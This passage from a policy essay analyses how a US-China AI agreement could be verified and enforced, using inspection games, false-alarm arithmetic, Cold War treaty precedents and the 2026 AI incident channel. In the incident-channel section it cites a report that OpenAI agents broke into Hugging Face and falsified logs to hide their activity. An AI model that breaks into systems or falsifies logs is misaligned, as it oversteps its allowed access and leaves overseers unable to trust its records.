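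If the visit falls on that date, the cheat does equally well by starting on January 1 or by waiting until the visit is over. Either way, inspectors discover the violation after 1 / (1 + d) of a year on average, or 203 days. The penalty then need only exceed 56 percent of what a full year of hidden cheating would be worth, compared with 100 percent without a visit. The inspectors gain nothing by keeping the date secret.

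Training runs are too short for this schedule. If a forbidden run lasts 30 days and leaves no trace, inspectors would need 16 random visits every 30 days, or about 195 a year, to restore the original odds. If visits were evenly spaced and always exposed a violation, inspectors would have to visit each site twelve times a year to limit the delay in detection to about four weeks. For 50 sites, that is 600 visits a year. Even then, 10,000 hidden chips would pass MIRI's proposed ceiling within days.

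Instruments that run continuously work much better against short violations, because p is then 1. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs within a day. With P = 30, a detection rate of 87 percent deters cheating for any gain up to about 200, compared with 120 at 80 percent, provided that someone can stop the run before it finishes.

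### Penalties that nobody carries out

P is worth only as much as the cheat's belief that it will follow. If the inspecting state acts on a proven violation with probability a, and otherwise lets the cheat keep its gain, the condition becomes

a × pd > G / (G + P)

With the original numbers and a = 0.5, inspectors need 32 visits instead of 16. If a falls below 0.31, they cannot deter cheating even by visiting every site.

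Under MAIM the penalty is sabotage, and a government might well hesitate to carry it out. By the time it learns of a violation, its threat has already failed to deter, and sabotage could start a war. A more severe penalty may be harder to act on. A penalty of 30 that is certain to follow deters more than a penalty of 100 that follows 30 percent of the time. At G = 10, the first requires pd above 25 percent and the second above 30 percent.

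Sabotage is also a weak penalty if it destroys only the secret project, because a cheating state then loses little more than the money it spent. With G = 10 and P = 1, inspectors would have to catch 91 percent of violations to deter cheating. This is close to the objection that RAND's analysts raised against MAIM. Sabotage does take away the gain, however, which no fine can do. It is most useful against a large prize when it comes early enough, but the penalty has to come from something the state would otherwise have kept, such as its lawful data centers or the treaty itself.

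### A pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies an inspection game to an AI treaty. In the game, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI models, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. Either can secretly resume improving its models. If monitors find out in time, the other country resumes too, so the only penalty for cheating is losing the pause.

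Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control of the strategic future is worth 4, split evenly unless one country breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is then 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that successfully breaks out expects 3.2.

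With the payoffs above, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it isn't caught and loses 1.5 if it is, so monitors have to catch cheating at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent, of the time to deter it. The threat to race in response is credible because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting.

Deterring a breakout is a much weaker standard than preventing one. At Gan's threshold, a country that broke out would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. That much monitoring would cost each country 5.2, but the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so both would refuse.

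The threshold also rises during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, which gives monitors 12 months to notice. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months. Monitoring must therefore intensify, and eventually it costs more than the pause is worth. The table gives the last month in which a three-year pause is still worth keeping.

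| Cost of monitoring | Response is immediate | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never worth starting | Never worth starting | Never worth starting |

At the baseline cost, a two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by eight months. Gan finds that the pause would last longer, until month 25.5, if the follower also had to match the leader's safety research and monitors could verify that it did, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

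When rivals are closer together, the follower can catch up sooner. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two would never agree to pause at the baseline cost, but at half that cost they could at least begin a pause. This suggests that each narrowing of the American lead in compute makes a pause harder to police, which bears on the timing of an agreement between the United States and China.

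Gan calls the payoffs illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on them. The model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs only money. It therefore leaves out the secrets that inspections expose, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including false alarms or exposed secrets would probably shorten the pause. Another assumption shortens it, because the game treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, although in Gan's own calibration the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced systems first. If only reaching those systems first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

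The threat to resume racing can also fail if the race is too dangerous. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the scenario behind the calibration, in which a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather tolerate a breakout than resume racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. At the baseline cost, the pause is then worth keeping only until month 10.4. During those first six months, the two countries would need a penalty other than resuming the race.

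## Handling a suspected violation

In practice, inspectors would start with a warning sign, such as an unusual power meter reading, a gap in a chip count or a photograph of an unexplained building. Most of these signs would have innocent causes, so the two governments need an agreed way to decide whether a violation has occurred while there is still time to stop it.

### How many alarms are real

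Suppose that instruments test 200 declared sites every day and wrongly flag an innocent site 0.1 percent of the time. They will produce 200 × 365 × 0.001 = 73 false alarms a year, about one every five days. Suppose also that one site cheats for one day in the year, and that the instruments have an 87 percent chance of noticing, the rate that a simulated power meter achieved within a day against disguised training runs. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is then

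0.87 / (0.87 + 73) ≈ 1.2 percent

A government that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong about 84 times for each time it was right.

Repeated alarms at one site are much stronger evidence than a single alarm. An innocent site has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off alarms on two given days in a row, so 200 innocent sites would together produce a pair by chance about once in fourteen years. A site that cheated on both days would produce a pair 76 percent of the time. If one of the 200 sites cheats this way each year, 91 percent of pairs are genuine, as are more than 99.9 percent of runs of three. If one site cheats only every twenty years, about a third of pairs are genuine, though three alarms in a row would still be nearly conclusive.

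These figures assume that each false alarm is independent of the last, which will often be untrue. A company may answer requests in large batches every night for a month, and this can look like training each time. A badly fitted sensor can keep causing false alarms until somebody repairs it. If half of all false alarms recur the next day, the 200 sites produce about 36 false pairs a year, and only 2 percent of pairs are genuine.

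Misses can also repeat, as they did for the simulated meter, so a month without alarms is much weaker evidence of compliance than thirty independent tests would be.

Inspectors would therefore learn more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one. They could follow up each alarm by recomputing a sample of the site's declared work. If this second test catches 80 percent of cheating sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones, the 73 false alarms a year would fall to less than one. About half of the alarms it confirms would be genuine, which is enough to justify a visit but hardly an attack.

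### From alarm to penalty

The table sets out one possible procedure. The deadlines are only illustrative, and they assume that inspectors already have instruments at the site.

| Step | What happens | Deadline | What it should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the data | Inspectors look for faulty equipment and run a different test | Hours | Whether the alarm has a technical cause |
| Ask for an explanation | The host government supplies logs and repair records | 1 day | Whether an innocent cause fits the records |
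| Consult | Technical staff from both sides compare evidence in a standing commission | 3 days | Which facts the two sides still dispute |
| Inspect at short notice | Inspectors visit the site and check the hardware, recordings and stored files | 1 week | Whether the forbidden work took place |
| Publish | The accusing government releases its evidence | After a finding or a refusal | Whether other countries accept the accusation |
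| Penalize | The accusing government withdraws benefits, imposes sanctions or, at the extreme, turns to sabotage | After publication | Whether the violation stops |

If rechecking clears nine alarms in ten, about seven a year will reach the other government. That government's explanation will be of little use unless inspectors can check it. Hashes of the site's logs, recorded before the alarm, would help because the owner could not then rewrite the logs to fit its explanation without being detected.

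A standing commission gives these exchanges a regular place and staff who know each other. The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the United States and the Soviet Union could raise compliance questions, exchange information voluntarily and agree on how to dismantle forbidden equipment. It was useful for gray areas. Pavel Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) reports that the two sides worked out agreed statements on disputed points, such as what counted as testing a weapon as a missile defense. The United States and China already have a more modest forum, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which held its annual session in Shanghai in 2026, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). It deals with safety at sea and in the air, so it has no experience judging whether a country has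 broken a limit.

Consultation can also help the side that wants to delay. In November 1993 the commission began discussing where to draw the line between forbidden missile defenses and permitted short-range ones. During the talks, Washington declared one of its disputed systems compliant and tested it in April 1995. Podvig thinks Russia could have filed a formal complaint if it had not been in the talks. Instead, Russian officials could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior". An AI agreement should state that joining talks doesn't waive the right to file a formal complaint, and should freeze the disputed activity until the talks end.

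Freezing a training run is technically easy because developers save the model's weights at intervals and can resume later. If each of the seven alarms a year led to a week-long pause at a site with 100,000 chips, the idle chips would cost about $235 million a year at two dollars per chip-hour. A rival could raise alarms just to slow a competitor down, so the accuser might have to pay for the pause when an inspection clears the site.

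### Six years over a radar

The dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk went through most of these steps. The radar broke the ABM Treaty's rule that new early-warning radars must stand at the edge of a country. American satellites found it in July 1983, while it was still under construction. It consisted of two ten-story buildings almost 3,000 miles from the northeast Soviet border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

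The American representative on the commission, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar broke the treaty. Moscow answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. A secret American report, which The Washington Times described in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, concluded that the radar could not track space launches. The treaty's rule was about location, but nobody disputed where the radar stood, so the two sides argued about its purpose. Negotiators who draw up compute zones should be wary of exceptions that depend on what a building is for.

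The commission did not settle the matter. It met in confidence, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Confidentiality can make it easier for a government to back down, but this dispute was already public. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that President Reagan's government played down the commission in its first term, and that press reports of Soviet cheating left less room for useful talks. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called the commission a technical forum for ambiguities, when "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Soviet government answered the American charges with similar ones.

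The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) then increased the pressure by ruling out any strategic arms agreement while the radar stood. It also threatened to call the radar a material breach, which could have given Washington grounds to suspend its own obligations. Although the Soviet side had slowed construction, the statement insisted that the radar be dismantled.

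Moscow looked for a way to resolve the dispute without admitting a violation. During that review, a Soviet official said informally that the two countries might run the radar together to track objects in deep space, and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. In October 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into an international space research center, according to Asia Times. One ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

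In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told his parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He defended dismantling it as a way to save the treaty, clear the path to a strategic arms agreement and gain the standing to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, 1989). On his account, Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar, without anyone attacking it, in good part because of what it wanted from other agreements.

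### Could an AI dispute last that long?

The dispute took 75 months, but the United States could tolerate the delay because the radar was unfinished for most of that time and would have mattered mainly as one part of a nationwide defense that would have taken years more to build.

An AI violation would leave much less time to respond. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted about thirteen times as long as the 5.7-month breakout in Gan's model of a pause. A site with 100,000 H100s could match the computation of Grok 4's training run in two to six months. It could pass MIRI's proposed ceiling in about eight hours, before the other government had explained the alarm. With a ceiling that strict, the procedure could rarely prevent a violation, though it could still lead to punishment.

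The remedy would also be weaker, because a developer that deletes a forbidden model may still have a copy. By contrast, satellite images could show the Soviet Union dismantling a radar, and even a half-demolished radar was unusable.

Disputes over buildings are less urgent than others because satellites can detect a large data center early in its construction. If the owner stopped construction during the dispute, the two sides could spend a year on the question without much risk. This is a good reason to write as many rules as possible about things that are visible before they are dangerous, such as new sites outside an agreed zone or bunkers around existing ones.

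### When a threat of sabotage comes in

Under MAIM the threat is in the background from the start. It first makes sense to voice it when the host refuses a short-notice inspection, or carries on after inspectors have confirmed a violation. By then the threatening government should know that the forbidden work is taking place, and in which building. It should also know whether the training run is finished, because destroying the chips would not remove a model that the owner has already copied elsewhere. If the site belonged to an American company, Beijing would also need to know whether Washington had approved the work or could still stop it.

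A government might not wait to learn all this. If its only choices were to strike or do nothing, it would do better to strike whenever

(chance of guilt) × (harm of a missed violation) > (chance of innocence) × (harm of a mistaken strike)

With the figures above, attacking on a single alarm is the better choice if a missed violation is more than 84 times as bad as attacking a harmless site. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might well believe that it is that bad. The higher the stakes, the weaker the evidence it would act on, which is a serious problem for a standoff that rests on very high stakes. The best protection is to give the government other choices, such as a freeze or a quick inspection.

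*Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which a state wrongly believes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI system yet in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its frontier work. To uphold deterrence, the state considers firing missiles at the site, which would risk nuclear escalation. The danger grows if AI projects become so well defended that hacking and covert sabotage stop working, leaving only missiles. Even today, the paper notes, states with advanced cyber forces have carried out few cyberattacks with severe effects, including in wartime.

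The paper still does not reject deterrence. A race to build advanced AI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and the paper leaves open which risk is greater. The procedure above might also interrupt the paper's scenario, because a host with nothing to hide could admit inspectors, though a refusal would not prove guilt, as Iraq showed.

The procedure also fits badly with the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. Covert sabotage depends on deniability, and a state that has publicly complained about a site will be the obvious suspect when the site's cooling system fails. A state that prefers to act covertly therefore has a reason to skip the complaint and the steps that would have caught a mistaken suspicion. Sabotage during the talks would also damage the evidence. An agreement could forbid sabotage until the steps are complete, though a state that thought it was running out of time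 might ignore the rule.

### What the incident channel could carry

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the words of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House used nearly the same wording, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI", but did not say what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. As of November 19, the details were still to come, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

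US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct line that the United States and China could use to promptly warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). VOA asked specialists what might prompt its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff.

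The channel would be most useful for showing that an incident was accidental. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A call would help, but the caller would need evidence, and a government could unknowingly pass on false records. VOA cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

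Under MAIM, the channel has another use. If a fire or a software fault ruined a training run, the owner might suspect sabotage, and its rival could use the channel to deny involvement and share what it knew. A denial alone would prove little, because a saboteur would also deny involvement.

The channel suits the second step in the table, asking for an explanation, and little beyond it. The published texts contain no limits that a state could violate, give neither side a right to inspect, and set no deadline for a reply. The channel also relies on a government wanting to report its own problem, whereas a state running a secret training project wants to hide it. A state that used the channel to accuse a rival might have to reveal how it learned of the suspected violation.

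Both sides may have accepted the line for reporting accidents because it sets no limits on them. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap.

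The Chinese text lists the AI channel separately from a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. If a missile hit a data center, the call would probably go through the military line, to officers who might not know that the site had been under suspicion. Staff on both lines would need to share a list of open disputes, so that an officer who heard of an explosion could at least check whether anyone had a motive to attack the site.

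## Moving from transparency to formal limits

The measures proposed to stabilize AI deterrence would not themselves limit AI development. A government could declare every data center, build new ones in remote areas, admit inspectors every month and still double the size of its training runs each year. The measures could make a ceiling on AI development easier to agree on later, though some would help much more than others.

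### What each measure contributes

Declarations would help most, because negotiators can't set a national ceiling without knowing roughly how much compute each country has. Starting them early would also help, because uncertainty about existing chips matters less as the total grows. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 has a range about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, or roughly two thirds of China's total compute. If that total doubled every year and inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the same gap would be about 8 percent of the total after three years. This would help with a loose ceiling on national compute. Under a strict ceiling on training runs, such as MIRI's 10²⁴ operations, the hidden chips would be as dangerous as before, however small their share.

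Inspections would leave both sides with trained people, tested equipment and procedures they had already used. When Washington and Moscow moved from the INF Treaty to START I, they already had escorts, an American inspection agency and a working post at Votkinsk. The equipment would carry over less well for AI. Seals and serial numbers show that chips are present, but verifying a ceiling on training runs also requires power meters, network taps or recomputation to show what the chips did.

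An AI inspector would have an easier job under a ceiling, because complete logs can show whether any run exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

Remote siting would contribute almost nothing to formal limits, because a chip's location doesn't change how many operations it can perform. It would help only if the two governments turned the remote areas into fixed zones, as the missile treaties did, so that inspectors had a bounded area to search.

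### What a ceiling still needs

Negotiators would first have to agree on what to count, which could be chips, megawatts, operations per training run or the speed of linked chips. The United States and China are at an earlier stage. Before their first round of talks in 2026, Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

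Agreeing on the level of a limit would be as hard as agreeing on the unit used to measure it. The United States hosted almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, so a freeze at current levels would lock in the American lead. An equal ceiling set above China's current level would at first restrict only the United States.

Both sides would also need confidence that the declarations were complete, and that takes time even with a cooperative state. Japan brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force in December 1999, and the agency took until 2004 to conclude that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A training run takes weeks or months, so a ceiling would probably have to start before either side had that much confidence in the other's declarations.

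Rahman uses an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would therefore have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in one to three months, so the threshold for registering a cluster would have to fall too.

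A treaty could handle this by lowering the ceiling by a fixed factor each year unless both governments agree otherwise. The ceiling would then keep falling during a deadlock, whereas a fixed ceiling would loosen in effect as methods improved. The schedule would help even if it lowered the ceiling too slowly. If the ceiling halved each year while methods improved threefold, the effective ceiling would rise about 3.4-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold under a fixed ceiling. But companies keep their best methods secret, and the state with the better ones would have a strong incentive to understate progress.

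Finally, both governments would have to accept the penalty. Under MAIM the penalty is sabotage, which one side carries out without the other's consent. A treaty needs something that each side can lose and the other can lawfully take away. The obvious candidates are access to American chips and Chinese rare earths. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House still had concerns about rare earth shortages after the September summit.

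Washington has already used much of its half. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A threat to cut off chips is weak if most are already cut off, and it weakens further as China builds its own. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy under license, though he thought China's own were probably many years behind. To use chips as a penalty, Washington would have to sell more of them first and then threaten to stop, which American politics makes unlikely.

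### From silos to warheads

The best precedent for reaching strict limits in stages is the series of agreements on long-range nuclear missiles. The first, the 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), counted only what satellites could see.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | Satellites and other national technical means |
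| SALT II, 1979, never ratified | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for types that could carry several warheads or cruise missiles | The same, plus an agreed list of totals |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles in a band of ranges, down to zero | Exchanged inventories, site visits, posts at factory gates |
| START I, 1991 | Launchers and warheads, with a set number of warheads assumed for each type of missile | The same methods, plus counts of the warheads on sample missiles |
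| New START, 2010 | Launchers and the warheads actually deployed | Inventories and site visits, with counts on missiles that inspectors picked |

SALT I froze the number of silos without stating the number. American officials used their own intelligence to put the Soviet total at 1,618. The Soviet government first agreed to a joint list of totals in SALT II.

SALT II also shows how negotiators can limit something they cannot see. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore counted every launcher of a type that had been tested with multiple-warhead missiles as if it held one, even if the missile inside carried a single warhead. A similar rule for AI would count every large cluster as if it were training a frontier model. Inspectors would not need to know its workload, and an owner who wanted an exemption would have to make the cluster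 visibly different, for example by giving it links too slow for training. The rule would burden companies that only answer users' requests, because their clusters would count against their country's limit even though they were not training frontier models.

Inspectors first went to Soviet missile bases in 1988, 16 years after SALT I, and the delay was due more to politics than to equipment. Moscow had refused intrusive visits since the test-ban talks, but under Gorbachev it accepted short-notice inspections of military exercises in Europe in 1986, and the INF Treaty followed a year later. Under START I, the inspected side could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The covers were a simple information barrier, and they worked because inspectors only needed to verify the number of warheads.

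The two governments first accepted a crude limit, chosen to fit what they could already observe, and added inspections when they wanted finer limits. This is nearly the reverse of the progression from openness to limits that supporters of transparency sometimes describe. The history is good evidence that a crude limit can improve, but much weaker evidence that openness produces a limit where none exists.

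The crude limit also did some harm. SALT I did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile, and each side added several thousand strategic warheads over the next decade. An AI agreement that froze the power of large data centers would leave a similar opening. A site with fixed power can hold about 1.6 times as much compute each year as the year before. If methods also improve threefold a year, the models it can train improve as if its compute had grown 4.8-fold a year. After two years, the frozen site would be equivalent to about 23 of the original. AI negotiators also have much less time. The computing capacity of the largest data center has been doubling every seven months, so a gap of 16 years between the first limit and the first inspection would be far too long.

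### Does transparency lead anywhere?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the standoff is temporary and pushes states toward verification, because a state vulnerable to sabotage has a reason to show that its sites are harmless. Once inspections work, states can rely less on threats.

That reasoning seems to support inspections, but it does not obviously support formal limits. The threatened state wants to avoid sabotage, and if a clean inspection protects its sites, it has no further reason to accept a limit on how many it builds. Transparency could then become a substitute for limits. Each government would stop fearing a surprise, companies would get used to the paperwork, and politicians could point to the inspections when somebody asked for more.

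Something like this happened with nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty ended the fallout that had alarmed the public, but governments didn't finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could have monitored a complete ban from the late 1960s, so a lack of good instruments can't have been the main obstacle for most of that time.

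The missile agreements went beyond transparency partly because each side kept fearing the weapons that the treaties limited. In AI, the outcome probably depends on which danger governments fear most. If they mainly fear that a rival will secretly pull ahead, declarations and inspections relieve that fear, and the process may stop there. If they fear losing control of the systems, seeing a rival's project clearly won't reassure them and might alarm them. Daley's advance notices are also unlikely to lead smoothly to a ceiling, because notices stop being enough once a small lead could become permanent, and by then the country in the lead has the least reason to sign.

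Negotiators can make the first agreement less likely to become a dead end by giving it an expiry date. SALT I lasted five years and committed both sides to keep negotiating. It expired in October 1977 without a successor, and both governments went on observing it until they signed SALT II in 1979. An AI agreement would need a much shorter term, perhaps a year or two.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

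US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the talks' drift into trade disputes to Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI before the 2026 talks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president.

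Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the aim was to share best practices that would keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned session as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two sides had just held that session when Xi arrived in Washington.

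Xi's state visit, from September 23 to 25, produced the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. Together they are seventh on a list of eight understandings that Xinhua, China's state news agency, published on September 26. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Cold War hotline is a sobering comparison for the incident channel, because Washington and Moscow agreed to it in June 1963, nine years before they limited any offensive missile.

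The two presidents met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government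 has explained how anyone would monitor it.

As of December 2026, the two governments have not announced any agreement to declare or inspect data centers, or any limit on training. They may meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

American officials have also refused to slow down. "We can't pause," Bessent said on September 8. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. That position is hard to reconcile with joint guardrails, unless they are very light. Bessent's objection, at least, would no longer apply if inspectors could show that China had paused, though he might raise another.

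Beijing's position is less blunt. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. The state broadcaster CCTV came closer to stating terms in a post before the September talks. According to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), CCTV asked Washington to separate security threats from technological competition, and to show first that any rules would bind American companies. It also raised joint testing, and possibly regulation, of abilities that could do serious harm. None of this is an offer to slow down, and the distinction between security and competition would let Beijing treat a ceiling on compute as a competitive tactic.

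Trump said on November 20 that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, which might make a later agreement simpler. If he enforced this, more American compute would be in the United States, and a declaration between two governments would cover more of it without involving host countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

### What the talks should aim for

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest. They think officials and technical experts should compare how they test models for cyberattack and weapons risks, how they keep models under control, and how they handle failures that could damage infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the phrase "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and their example is the 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons, which each government made because it already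 thought the policy wise.

Parallel action has the practical advantage of needing no verification. A state that would keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons anyway does not have to check whether its rival does the same. For the same reason, parallel action does not lead to a ceiling. A ceiling matters only where a state would prefer to race if its rival held back, and in that case a parallel promise is worth little without inspections. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might come after a period of building trust, but they conclude that the two countries should not aim at a binding treaty or even shared norms. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who would seek some constraints on China's AI development in exchange for modest ones on America's.

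The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, would go further, though it does not expect a treaty soon. Its report, written before the September talks, proposed that the two governments set up an emergency line, define a genuine security threat from frontier AI, schedule a working group on slowing development, and publish their research on controlling AI models. It also proposed that the presidents issue a joint statement on the risk of losing control. The September summit produced the emergency line and a month for the next exchange, but no definition of a security threat.

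The report also judges China's demand for rules on American companies to be mostly met already, which looks generous. Under an accord with the White House, six American companies have promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, Illinois will not require independent audits of frontier models until January 2028, and Beijing would have little reason to trust auditors whom the companies chose.

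Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside those companies. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories warn that AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not specify how that would work.

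The signatories' target is hard to verify because automated development leaves less evidence than a large training run. A ceiling on compute would be easier to check, but it would slow automated research only indirectly, by limiting the experiments that AI systems could run. Anthropic has asked for a pacing mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective", but nobody has yet shown one that rival states could verify.

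The most useful next step for the dialogue would probably be to define a genuine threat, as the Center for American Progress asked. If officials defined it by something inspectors can measure, such as a training run above a certain size or a score on an agreed test, they would have the first part of a formal limit. If they defined it as terrorists obtaining a model, which is closer to how Bessent has described the talks, they could cooperate for years without needing to inspect each other's data centers.
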